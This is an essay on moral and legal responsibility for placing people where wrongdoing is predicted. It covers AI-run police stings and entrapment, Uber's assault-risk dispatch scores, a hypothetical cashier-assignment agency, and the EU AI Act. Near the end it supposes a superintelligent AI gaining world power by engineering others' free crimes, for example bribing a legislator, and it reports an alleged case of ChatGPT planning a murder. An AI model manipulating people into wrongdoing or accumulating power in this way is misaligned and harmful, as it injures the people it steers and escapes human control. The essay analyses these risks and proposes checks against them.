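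Felipe Rodriguez, a retired New York detective who teaches criminal justice, expects defence lawyers to argue entrapment because the picture isn't real. Mike Lawlor, a former prosecutor, replies that police may lie about their age, and that they entrap someone only if they talk him into a crime he would not otherwise have committed. Lawlor's argument is stronger. The Model Penal Code condemns lies about what is legal, but a false photograph misleads a man about whom he is going to meet, not about whether meeting a 14-year-old for sex is a crime.

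### An automated sting, step by step

Suppose a police force looking for people who illegally sell prescription painkillers has software run a persona called Dana from the first message to the last. This case is hypothetical, but police already use most of what it involves.

The software first chooses targets. It might look for people who have posted offers to sell pills, which would give police a reason to suspect them. It might instead look for anyone who has mentioned a recent operation and so probably has pills left over. If it also ranks people by how likely they are to say yes to Dana, it will pick out people who are kind or short of money as well as dealers.

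Dana then makes contact. In Hartford, police posted an advertisement and waited, so every man they arrested had contacted them first. Lawlor compares this to an officer standing on a corner in a neighbourhood known for drugs while drivers pull up and ask the price. But police sometimes write first. In a Montana case that the Department of Justice describes, officers posing as a 12-year-old girl contacted a man on Facebook in March 2024 and exchanged messages with him for nearly twelve weeks. A jury found him guilty in 2025. Someone who answers an advertisement has shown some interest before police know he exists, but accepting a friend request is not evidence of that interest.

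In the conversation that follows, Dana gives a man an opportunity if she asks whether he has any pills to sell and offers the usual street price. If he says no, and she writes back that the pain is keeping her from work or offers three times the price, she is now inducing him to sell. The informer who begged Sherman for drugs did much the same. Software that adapts to each answer will tend to move from opportunity to inducement unless somebody sets a rule against it, because it responds to a refusal by trying something else.

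Inducement can also begin before anyone mentions a crime. Dana could spend two months becoming a lonely man's friend and then ask only once. He would agree immediately, and a jury that saw only the last page of messages would think he was ready and willing. The postal inspectors did something similar to Jacobson by sending him letters for 26 months.

The man agrees on a price and a place, and officers arrest him when he arrives with the pills. An officer could read the whole conversation before the arrest and call it off if Dana had pressed the man. It would be better to make the software stop the first time he refuses. Police could enforce that rule more easily with software than with a paid informer like Hussain, who spent months trying to persuade Cromitie.

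### What automation changes

The undercover officer in the Canadian case of Corey Ramelson texted him for 27 minutes before mentioning her supposed age. Ten thousand conversations of that length would take 4,500 hours, or more than two years of work for one officer, although an officer can hold several at once. Software can hold all of them in the same week at little extra cost.

Limits on officers' time used to protect people whom police had little reason to approach. In the operation that caught Ramelson, replies to the first advertisements overwhelmed the officers. They later lowered the age of the fictitious girl from 16 to 14, partly to concentrate on the most serious offences. With software to handle the replies, police would not have had to choose which offences to concentrate on.

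AI decoys also make it easier for police to persist, because software can repeat an offer every month for years. Yaffe's argument about police who keep making offers until the target accepts used to apply to few real operations, since most officers eventually have to move on to another case.

The ability to tailor a decoy to its target may matter most. The agent who visited Sorrells happened to learn that the two had served in the same army division, and he used this to persuade him. Software can read a target's posts, find out that he has lost a brother or fallen behind on the rent, and give Dana a matching history. It could also test several versions of her on similar people and keep the one that gets the most sales. Such testing would be an efficient way to learn what makes people give in, rather than who was already selling.

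Automation could help defendants by keeping a full record of every message, including those to people who refused. Jurors in Cromitie's case had to rely heavily on Hussain's word. Judges applying the Model Penal Code now have to guess how many people would agree to a plain request and how many would agree only under pressure, but a police force with thousands of logged conversations could compare the numbers.

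A log would help only if defendants could see all of it. Criminal Legal News asks whether detectives could leave messages out and whether the records are tamper-proof. A police force that treats its software as a trade secret when its own county asks about it may be no more willing to explain it to a defence lawyer. Even a perfect log would not show what people would have done if Dana had not written to them.

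### Project Raphael

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Ramelson* (2022) applied the rules from *Mack* and *Barnes* to online stings. Between 2014 and 2017, police in York Region, near Toronto, placed advertisements in the escort section of the website Backpage. Officers listed the seller's age as 18, the lowest the site allowed, but hinted that she was younger. Once a man had agreed to pay for sex, the officer told him that she was under age. If he carried on, police invited him to a hotel room and arrested him at the door. They arrested 104 men in 20 days of operation.

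The inspector who designed the project divided the men who replied into those who wanted only adults, those who were not looking for a minor but were open to it, and those who were looking for one. Most of them seem to have ended the conversation as soon as they learned the girl's age. The judges accepted that the project had probably affected many people who would not have offended on their own, and that this was a legitimate concern.

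They nevertheless ruled unanimously that police had not entrapped Ramelson. Police may offer people they do not individually suspect a chance to commit a crime if they reasonably suspect that this kind of crime is occurring in a precisely defined space and genuinely mean to investigate it. The space can be online, and here it was only one type of advertisement in one section of Backpage. A man had to click on the advertisement and send a text before he had contact with the police. The crime was also serious and hard to investigate in other ways. The judges held that police could legitimately target men who were merely indifferent to the girl's age, because Parliament had made it a crime to go ahead after learning her age, whatever the man had first been looking for.

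AI-altered photographs might have made the project fairer. Its advertisement showed faceless pictures of an officer in her thirties, and Ramelson remarked that the girls looked a bit older. A plainly childlike face would have put off men who wanted adults before they agreed to anything.

A persona that wrote to thousands of people would be harder to defend. If Dana messaged users across a general social network, the operation would almost certainly fail the test, because the judges repeated an earlier warning that entire social media platforms will "rarely, if ever" be precise enough. It might pass if she wrote only to members of a group where people openly traded pills. Writing first would not by itself make the operation fail, because the officers in *Barnes* also approached strangers. But those officers could speak to only a limited number of people in a day, and the judges stressed that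 online operations can reach far more people and let police invent identities more convincingly.

The decision would restrict Dana in two other ways. The crime that police offer must be connected and proportionate to the one they suspect, so she could not ask someone suspected of selling a few tablets to bring her a kilogram of heroin. American agents running stash-house stings have had much more freedom to propose crimes larger than the ones they suspect. The judges also accepted that a sting could catch indifferent people because of how Parliament had defined crimes against children, and they might not accept this for people who would never have thought of selling their leftover pills.

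### Who gets caught

Suppose Dana writes to 10,000 people. Fifty of them (0.5%) are already willing to sell, and all 50 agree. Dana persuades another 199, which is 2% of the remaining 9,950. Police catch 249 people, and about 80% of them offended only because Dana wrote to them.

The proportion is high because people who are not ready outnumber those who are by 199 to one, so even a weak temptation catches more of them than of those who are ready. It varies greatly with the choice of targets and the number of attempts. The second row below assumes that Dana makes ten attempts, each persuading 2% of those still holding out. The third assumes that she asks once, in a group where a tenth of the members are ready to sell.

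| Whom Dana approaches | Already ready | Persuaded | Share of those caught whom the approach made offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people, asked once | 50 | 199 | 80% |
| The same people, asked up to ten times | 50 | 1,820 | 97% |
| 10,000 members of a pill-trading group, asked once | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |

These rates are invented, and York's police kept no statistics from which to calculate real ones. But the third row supports the Canadian requirement of a precise space, because most of the people Dana catches there were ready to offend before she wrote, even though she is no gentler than in the first row.

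Looking at one target at a time understates what the police in the first row have set up. Each person they contact has only about a 2.5% chance of committing the crime, lower than the 5% risk that made the shopkeeper hardly an arranger at all. But the police can be practically certain that somebody will commit it, and can predict roughly how many people will.

American law might not protect the 199, because a single request at the usual price probably does not count as inducement. Dana could therefore cause four out of five of her offenders to offend and leave most of them without a defence.

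### American courts and legislatures

Montana's Supreme Court has heard a challenge to a sting that used an AI-altered photograph. According to Citizen Portal's *Justices question police tactics and 'outrageous government conduct' in online sting* (2026), the defence said that an assistant police chief had put the picture on a dating app and moved the conversation to text messages, and that officers then stopped the defendant with long guns drawn. It also argued that overtime pay encouraged officers to run such stings. The state replied that the defendant had sent most of the messages and that nobody had induced him. The judges took the case under advisement in June 2026. The defence relies on outrageous government conduct, a possible defence that the US Supreme Court left open in *Russell*. The photograph is only one of its complaints, so the court could decide the case without saying much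 about AI.

Lawyers have paid more attention to AI in police searches than to AI decoys. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) covers police access to people's chatbot histories and AI that reads number plates, but does not discuss entrapment. It finds little case law so far, even on surveillance.

Some campaigners want a ban instead of a test for judges to apply. In February 2026, New York's police disclosed that they use Ntrepid software that lets officers run dozens of fake social media accounts. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *S.T.O.P. Condemns Newly Revealed NYPD Fake Social Media Vendor* (2026) renewed the group's call for a state law against police use of fake accounts. Such a law would stop Dana from writing to 10,000 strangers, but it would also stop an officer from posing as a child to catch someone already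 looking for a child.

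## How far an AI that places people where it predicts wrongdoing is responsible

Unlike a police decoy, most software that puts people in tempting situations is not meant to catch anyone. Companies use it to fill shifts, match drivers with passengers and rank what people see on a screen. A few of the people affected will do wrong whatever the software selects. How far such a company is an arranger depends partly on what its software can predict.

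### Predicting one person

The digital twins' average accuracy of 71.7% overstates how well they captured their subjects. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the same data set to take part in 19 new studies and put the same questions to their twins. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. Accuracy measured how close the two answers were, so a twin that chose 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person chose 5 scored 0.833. The researchers also tested models that had less information about the person, or none.

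| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and religion | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins were not statistically more accurate with the 500 answers than with the 14 facts. Correlation is a better guide than accuracy to whether a model can tell one person from another, and a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

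Newer models may predict people better, but making a model a better chatbot does not necessarily improve its predictions. *Synthetic Personalities* cites evidence that the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot makes it behave less like people, and that giving a chatbot a persona does not improve its predictions about individuals. Specialized training seems more promising. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* mentions Centaur, a model that improved predictions about people and experiments that were new to it. Years of one cashier's till records might also give an employer better evidence than any questionnaire.

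### Uber's risk scores

Uber already estimates the risk of sexual assault when it matches drivers with passengers. The Star's *Uber’s festering sexual assault problem* (2025), a reprinted New York Times investigation, describes an internal presentation from 2017 on forecasting which pairings might lead to an incident. The forecasts used 43 predictors, including complaints about a "creepy driver" and the number of bars near the pickup. Uber built a tool called Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch, which scores possible pairings so that the company can choose a safer one. In a 2018 test in Los Angeles, it correctly predicted 15% of sexual assaults on basic trips. Uber was using it across the United States by 2022, but according to an internal document from 2024, the system "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk".

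Nilles (2025), Uber's head of safety for the Americas, replied to the investigation in *Uber's record on safety is clear*. She wrote that the tool had cut the rate of reported assaults and misconduct by 10% but could not reliably predict whether a particular trip would end in an incident. By her figures, the most serious reports come from about one trip in five million.

Suppose the tool flags the riskiest 1% of trips, and 15% of the most serious assaults happen on them. A flagged trip is then fifteen times as dangerous as the average trip, but the chance of such an assault is still only three in a million. Nilles is right that a flag is very weak evidence about any one driver, but a company that found safer pairings for the flagged trips could prevent up to 15% of the assaults.

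### A thousand tills

A hypothetical agency supplies cashiers to shops, and its software matches 1,000 workers with 1,000 unwatched tills for a month. Assignment A gives workers in debt the late shifts, when takings are largest, because they rarely turn a shift down. Assignment B gives those workers quieter tills. A earns the agency £30,000 more than B, but the software predicts 60 thefts under A and 20 under B, each of about £200 and by a different worker.

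A forecast of 60 thefts among 1,000 workers could mean that every worker has a 6% chance of stealing, or that 50 workers have an 80% chance each and the other 950 about 2%. Both forecasts could be well calibrated, which means that about 6% of the people with a 6% score go on to steal, about 80% of those with an 80% score, and likewise for other scores. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove that the agency knows which individuals are likely to steal. Either forecast would tell the agency that the shops will lose money, but only the second would let it pick out 50 workers who, like Sam, are each likely to steal.

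The difference between the two totals measures the agency's contribution. Choosing A adds 40 thefts, but this is a net figure. For example, 55 people might steal only under A, 15 only under B and 5 under both. Since only 20 people would steal under B, at least 40 of the 60 thieves under A would have stayed honest under B. If the police pick one of the 60 at random, the chance that the assignment made the difference is at least two in three. Perhaps nobody will ever find out which thieves would have stayed honest.

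The agency does not need the thefts. If every cashier were honest, it would still earn the extra £30,000 and its customers would be happier. By the test of failure, it therefore foresees the thefts without intending them.

It is harder to say whether the agency knowingly helps. If each worker independently has a 6% chance of stealing, the agency can be almost certain that some will steal, but an accomplice has to help with a particular crime. The agency would resemble Cox, which knew that some of its customers would go on sharing music illegally. With the second forecast, it would be closer to the manager's position, because it would have estimated a high chance of stealing for each of fifty named people. It would also have less excuse than the companies in *Taamneh*, which had not predicted any crimes. A prosecutor would still have to show that giving someone an ordinary shift counts as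 help.

As for the workers, Howard's duty not to make others more likely to do wrong would count against A on either forecast. The total increase is about 40 thefts in both. But a worker whose risk rises from 2% to 80% has a much stronger complaint than one whose risk rises from 2% to 6%, particularly if the agency relied on his debts to get him to take the shift.

Protecting the fifty can also wrong them. If the agency keeps them all off the late shifts, about ten people who would not have stolen anything lose work because software classed them as likely thieves.

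### Changing the objective

The software needs a rule for comparing earnings with thefts. A simple one is:

Score = earnings − (w × number of thefts)

Here w is the amount that the agency counts against each theft. A earns £30,000 more than B and brings 40 more thefts, so the software will choose A unless w is more than £750. It will therefore choose A whether the agency ignores thefts, setting w at zero, or counts only the £200 stolen each time. To get B, the agency would also have to count something for the workers who lose their jobs and get criminal records. An agency can therefore say truthfully that its software takes theft into account and still make the same choice as one that ignores theft.

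Now suppose the agency's contracts let it keep £500 in unpaid wages from anyone it dismisses for stealing. w is then −£500, and A beats B by £50,000. The agency would have chosen A without the £500, so its profit from the thefts is only a bonus.

But the same setting can change the choice. Assignment C leads to as many thefts as A but earns £10,000 less than B before counting any wages the agency keeps. The 40 extra thefts bring in £20,000, so the software picks C. If everyone turns out to be honest, the agency is £10,000 worse off than under B. In this case the plan does depend on the thefts, even if nobody at the agency wanted any. The software will keep finding assignments like C, much as Yaffe's police keep looking for an offer their target will accept. Once managers see this and leave the setting alone, it is fair to say that they intend the thefts.

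In the worst case, the agency needs the thefts to happen. It might want to dismiss 50 workers without severance pay, and tell the software to find an assignment that will let it dismiss at least that many for stealing. Only assignment A meets that requirement. This is version two of the shop case on a larger scale, and on Haeg's account each dismissal would complete a wrong that began with the rota.

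An outsider who saw only assignment A could not tell which of these agencies had chosen it. A court has to infer a human manager's purpose from evidence such as a refusal to let a customer watch the till. With software this simple, an expert could set w to zero and run it again. If it switched from C to B, the thefts had determined the original choice.

### Which baseline?

Assignment B also leads to 20 thefts. If choosing an assignment knowing that some people would steal were enough to set them up, the agency would be setting people up whichever assignment it chose, unless it left the tills empty. A God facing universal transworld depravity has the same problem, since every feasible world with free people contains some sin. We need something to compare an assignment with before we can say that it sets people up.

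Suppose assigning workers to tills at random would lead to 35 thefts, and the safest assignment would lead to 12 but cost £200,000 more than B.

| Compared with | Thefts in that case | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty tills | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| The safest assignment | 12 | 48 | 8 |
| Random matching | 35 | 25 | −15 |

If the baseline is empty tills, every employer counts as an arranger. If it is the safest assignment, an agency that chooses B is to blame, even though preventing those last eight thefts would cost £25,000 each. Random matching is a more sensible baseline because it isolates the effect of how the agency sorted people. A leads to more thefts than random matching would, and B leads to fewer.

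Random matching can still be wrong, however. If the manager had her 80% estimate but tossed a coin to decide whether Sam got the till, the coin toss would not excuse her. An agency should also be open to criticism for choosing an assignment with 34 thefts if one with 20 was available for a few pounds more. It seems best to use the random baseline to decide whether the agency steered people towards wrongdoing, and to ask separately whether it had a good enough reason to pass over safer assignments that it could afford. A fails the first test. It also fails the second, unless £30,000 justifies 40 more thefts and the harm to the people who commit them.

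Nilles argues that refusing all late-night requests from bars would leave people stranded, and that some would drive drunk or walk home unsafely. This is a good reason not to refuse the trips, but it doesn't support sending a particular driver when a safer one is nearby, which is the choice the tool was built to improve.

### Warning, supervision and reassignment

In November 2023, Jaylynn Dean, who was 19 and had been drinking, ordered an Uber to her hotel in Arizona. She said the driver raped her on the way. He did not face criminal charges. According to The Star's *Uber found liable in rape by driver* (2026), documents at the trial of her lawsuit showed that Uber had flagged the ride as higher risk moments before the pickup. Uber did not warn her, and an executive testified that doing so would have been "impractical".

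If a flagged trip carries a risk of a few in a million, almost every warning would be a false alarm, and passengers would soon ignore them. But Uber could have told all its passengers that, according to its own research, attacks typically happened late at night and at weekends, after pickups near bars, and that drunk passengers were especially vulnerable. The company left these patterns out of its public safety reports. The 2025 investigation quotes a presentation warning that information about days and times could mean "less users in high peak times". Nilles said the company did not want to frighten people into driving drunk.

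The agency could likewise tell the shops which tills are likely to lose money, and tell every cashier that someone will count the cash. It should not tell one cashier that the software predicts he will steal. That would insult him, and the forecast assumed he had not been told about it.

An advantage of supervision is that nobody has to guess who the thieves are. If a camera cost £10 a till and reduced the thefts under A from 60 to 15, the agency could buy 1,000 cameras, still earn £20,000 more than under B and have fewer thefts. It would then be hard to defend A without cameras. Uber found that drivers behaved better when they thought a camera might be recording, and a 2017 presentation described cameras as affordable. Uber decided not to require them, largely because giving drivers such orders might make them look like employees rather than contractors. Nilles also mentions practical difficulties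 and privacy concerns.

Reassignment burdens the worker most, so it requires evidence about what he has done. Steel reports in *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road* that Uber let many drivers with records of complaints keep working until passengers accused them of serious assaults. One driver in Pennsylvania drew three increasingly alarming reports in 15 days. Complaints from three different passengers are evidence about that driver's conduct, while the fact that he works near bars is not. By the same standard, the agency should move a cashier who has already stolen, but it should first watch the till if a cashier is merely in debt.

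### Who answers

American juries have started to decide whether Uber must pay for what its drivers do, and their reasons have differed so far. In the first trial, in California in 2025, the jury found that Uber was negligent but that its negligence was not a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm, according to one of her lawyers (Claims Journal, *Uber Found Not Liable in First US Trial*, 2025). The ride was in 2016, before the tool existed.

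Dean's jury reached nearly the opposite result in February 2026. It found no negligence and no defect in the app, but awarded her $8.5 million because she had reasonably taken the driver to be working for Uber. One juror told Courthouse News (*Uber liable for sexual assault by driver*) that the driver had shown no obvious red flags when Uber took him on. Uber said it would appeal. Dean's winning argument had nothing to do with prediction and would have been just as strong if Uber had never scored a trip. In April, a North Carolina jury also found against Uber in a smaller case, awarding $5,000 according to Fortune (2026). Uber settled the next federal test case just before opening statements, according to Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*.

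An earlier ruling in the same litigation, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 28* (2025), deals more directly with software. Judge Charles Breyer ruled that Uber's failure to block risky pairings could not be a product defect, which passengers could have sued over without proving that Uber had been careless. He accepted Uber's comparison of the algorithm to a dispatcher who sends drivers to passengers. He treated what data the algorithm uses, and whether that is enough to reduce assaults, as questions about how carefully Uber runs its service. He took a different view of the lack of an option to request a driver of the same sex, because it concerned how the app itself works.

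The comparison with a dispatcher seems right for the thousand tills too. The agency sets w and decides whether to buy cameras, so it should answer for the assignment much as the manager answers for her rota. The developer who sold it the software has less control, but would share the blame if it hid the theft forecasts from the agency or advertised a feature for finding workers who could be dismissed without severance. A shopkeeper is not to blame for accepting the cashier the agency sends, but may be if they have seen the forecast and still leave the till unwatched.

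In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines may leave a "responsibility gap", because their makers cannot predict what they will do and nobody else controls them. Perhaps the agency only told its software to fill the late shifts, and the software learned that people in debt accept them. Nobody forecast any thefts, and perhaps nobody was at fault in the first month. But by the second month the agency had recorded 60 thefts. Such gaps do exist, but they often last only until somebody should have checked the results.

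Philosophers disagree about whether the AI itself could be to blame. In a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons, Robert Sparrow argued that we can't hold a machine responsible because it can't suffer and so we can't punish it. In 2021, Christian List answered this kind of worry by comparing AI systems to companies. A company has no feelings of its own, yet people hold it responsible because it can form plans, respond to reasons and change its policies.

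A program that only calculates scores is a poor candidate for responsibility on either view, since it doesn't understand what is wrong with theft. An AI agent that managed the whole agency would be a better candidate if it wrote in its plan that fifty people would steal, correctly explained why this would be bad for them and placed them anyway. It might meet Blomberg's requirements of control and understanding. It is doubtful that it could feel guilt, and its developers gave it its aims through training, which looks rather like manipulation. But people don't choose their upbringing either, and Blomberg offers his conditions as sufficient for responsibility, not necessary.

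Blaming an AI agent does not have to reduce anyone else's blame. If the agent is to blame for the posting, the managers who set its goals and ignored its plan are no less to blame. This answers a fear often held by people who resist blaming machines, that companies will use the machines to escape blame.

### The AI Act and the chatbot lawsuits

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, prohibits using AI to predict the risk that someone will commit an offence "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's part in a crime, where that assessment already rests on objective facts. Freshfields explains that the aim is to judge people on what they have actually done, and that the ban covers both suppliers and users of such systems.

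The wording does not mention police, so an agency that used cashiers' debts and personalities to score their risk of theft might break the law. It could argue that it was forecasting losses, not crimes, though a cashier's theft is both. It could still consider earlier thefts, and it could predict which tills lose money, because the wording covers only predictions about people.

The article forbids the prediction but does not forbid the posting. If the agency never forecast thefts and set its software only to maximize fees, the software could choose assignment A every month without breaching this rule. The agency would also look less like an arranger, because nobody had predicted the thefts. A rule that protects workers from suspicion may therefore give employers a reason to avoid finding out whether thefts are likely, unless they also have a duty to check for thefts afterwards.

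Two other bans in Article 5 concern influence. INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* describes the first, which covers manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. A company can therefore breach it without intending the result, although the technique must also be likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that told cashiers that nobody counts the cash might fall under this ban, but silently giving someone a shift probably would not. The second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability or social or economic situation. It comes closest to covering assignment A, which works because people in debt rarely refuse a shift, but a court would have to find that the agency had distorted their behaviour and not just given them an opportunity.

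Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine for breaching the AI Act's newest bans as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and concern sexual images, not the placing of people.

Americans have sued over chatbots that allegedly led users into crime. In November 2026, James Gates of North Carolina sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on nine grounds after surviving an alleged poisoning the year before (Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026)). According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, he alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his estranged wife's delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing, then drew up a "personalized plan" for murdering him and getting away with it. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating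 with police. The headline of Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* counts this as the tenth homicide the chatbot has been accused of abetting in less than two years, although Gates survived.

If the allegations are true, ChatGPT did what Iago did and then gave practical help. OpenAI would still not be an arranger like the manager, because nobody there had predicted that this woman would try to kill her husband. The company could foresee only that some fraction of its hundreds of millions of users would plan crimes. Gates also alleges that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety, which would make it similar to the agency that sets w at zero. OpenAI could argue that his wife's free choice broke the link between the chatbot and the poisoning. That argument would be weaker if she was deluded, and weaker still if the chatbot had fed the delusion.

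### Emperor of the world

All these companies predict people badly. The philosopher Robert Adams considered perfect prediction in *An Anti-Molinist Argument* (1991). He wrote that someone who knew how every possible free creature would react to any mix of incentives "would probably not need omnipotence" to become emperor of the world.

Adams did not believe anyone could have this knowledge, because he thought nothing could make it true that a person would freely do something in circumstances that never arise. But a superintelligent AI would need only good estimates and the chance to try again. Suppose its plan requires ten people in turn to do something freely, and each has a 90% chance of doing it. The plan then has a 35% chance of success (0.9¹⁰). If the AI can find two substitutes for each person, equally likely to agree, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the plan 99% of the time.

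Even a ruler with perfect knowledge could not get people to do what they would not freely do in any circumstances. Adams reports that Molinists disagree about how much this matters. The Jesuit Francisco Suárez thought God could surely obtain almost any free act, while Plantinga argues that God might be unable to bring about the best patterns of free action. Unlike a Molinist God, an AI could not choose who exists or how they grew up, but it would often not need a particular person. To change the result of a close vote, it might be enough to find one legislator out of a hundred who would take a bribe and seat her at dinner beside someone who would offer one.

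The legislator would take the bribe freely and would be guilty. The AI would not have threatened or lied to anyone, and under the rule about intervening acts it would not have caused the crime. That rule does little harm when arrangers can only guess what people will do, but a ruler that predicted well enough could get nearly everything it wanted by arranging for other people to commit wrongs for which they would be guilty.

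The AI's other excuses would be weaker than the manager's. It could not claim ignorance, and with millions of possible arrangements it could rarely say that it had nobody else to assign. Molina's defence that God has no duty to prevent sin would not apply to it either, because it did not create people, they owe it nothing, and its developers have the same duties to their neighbours as a swordmaker does.

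The AI could fairly say that it foresaw some wrongdoing whatever it did, even if it did nothing. Developers could allow for that by using the test of failure as a design rule. Before the AI acted, a separate program would check whether its plan would still work if everybody involved behaved well, and would reject the plan if not. The dinner and assignment C would fail this check. Assignment A would pass, so the AI would still need a high enough value of w. The check also would not stop the AI from becoming emperor, because people can hand over power without doing anything wrong.
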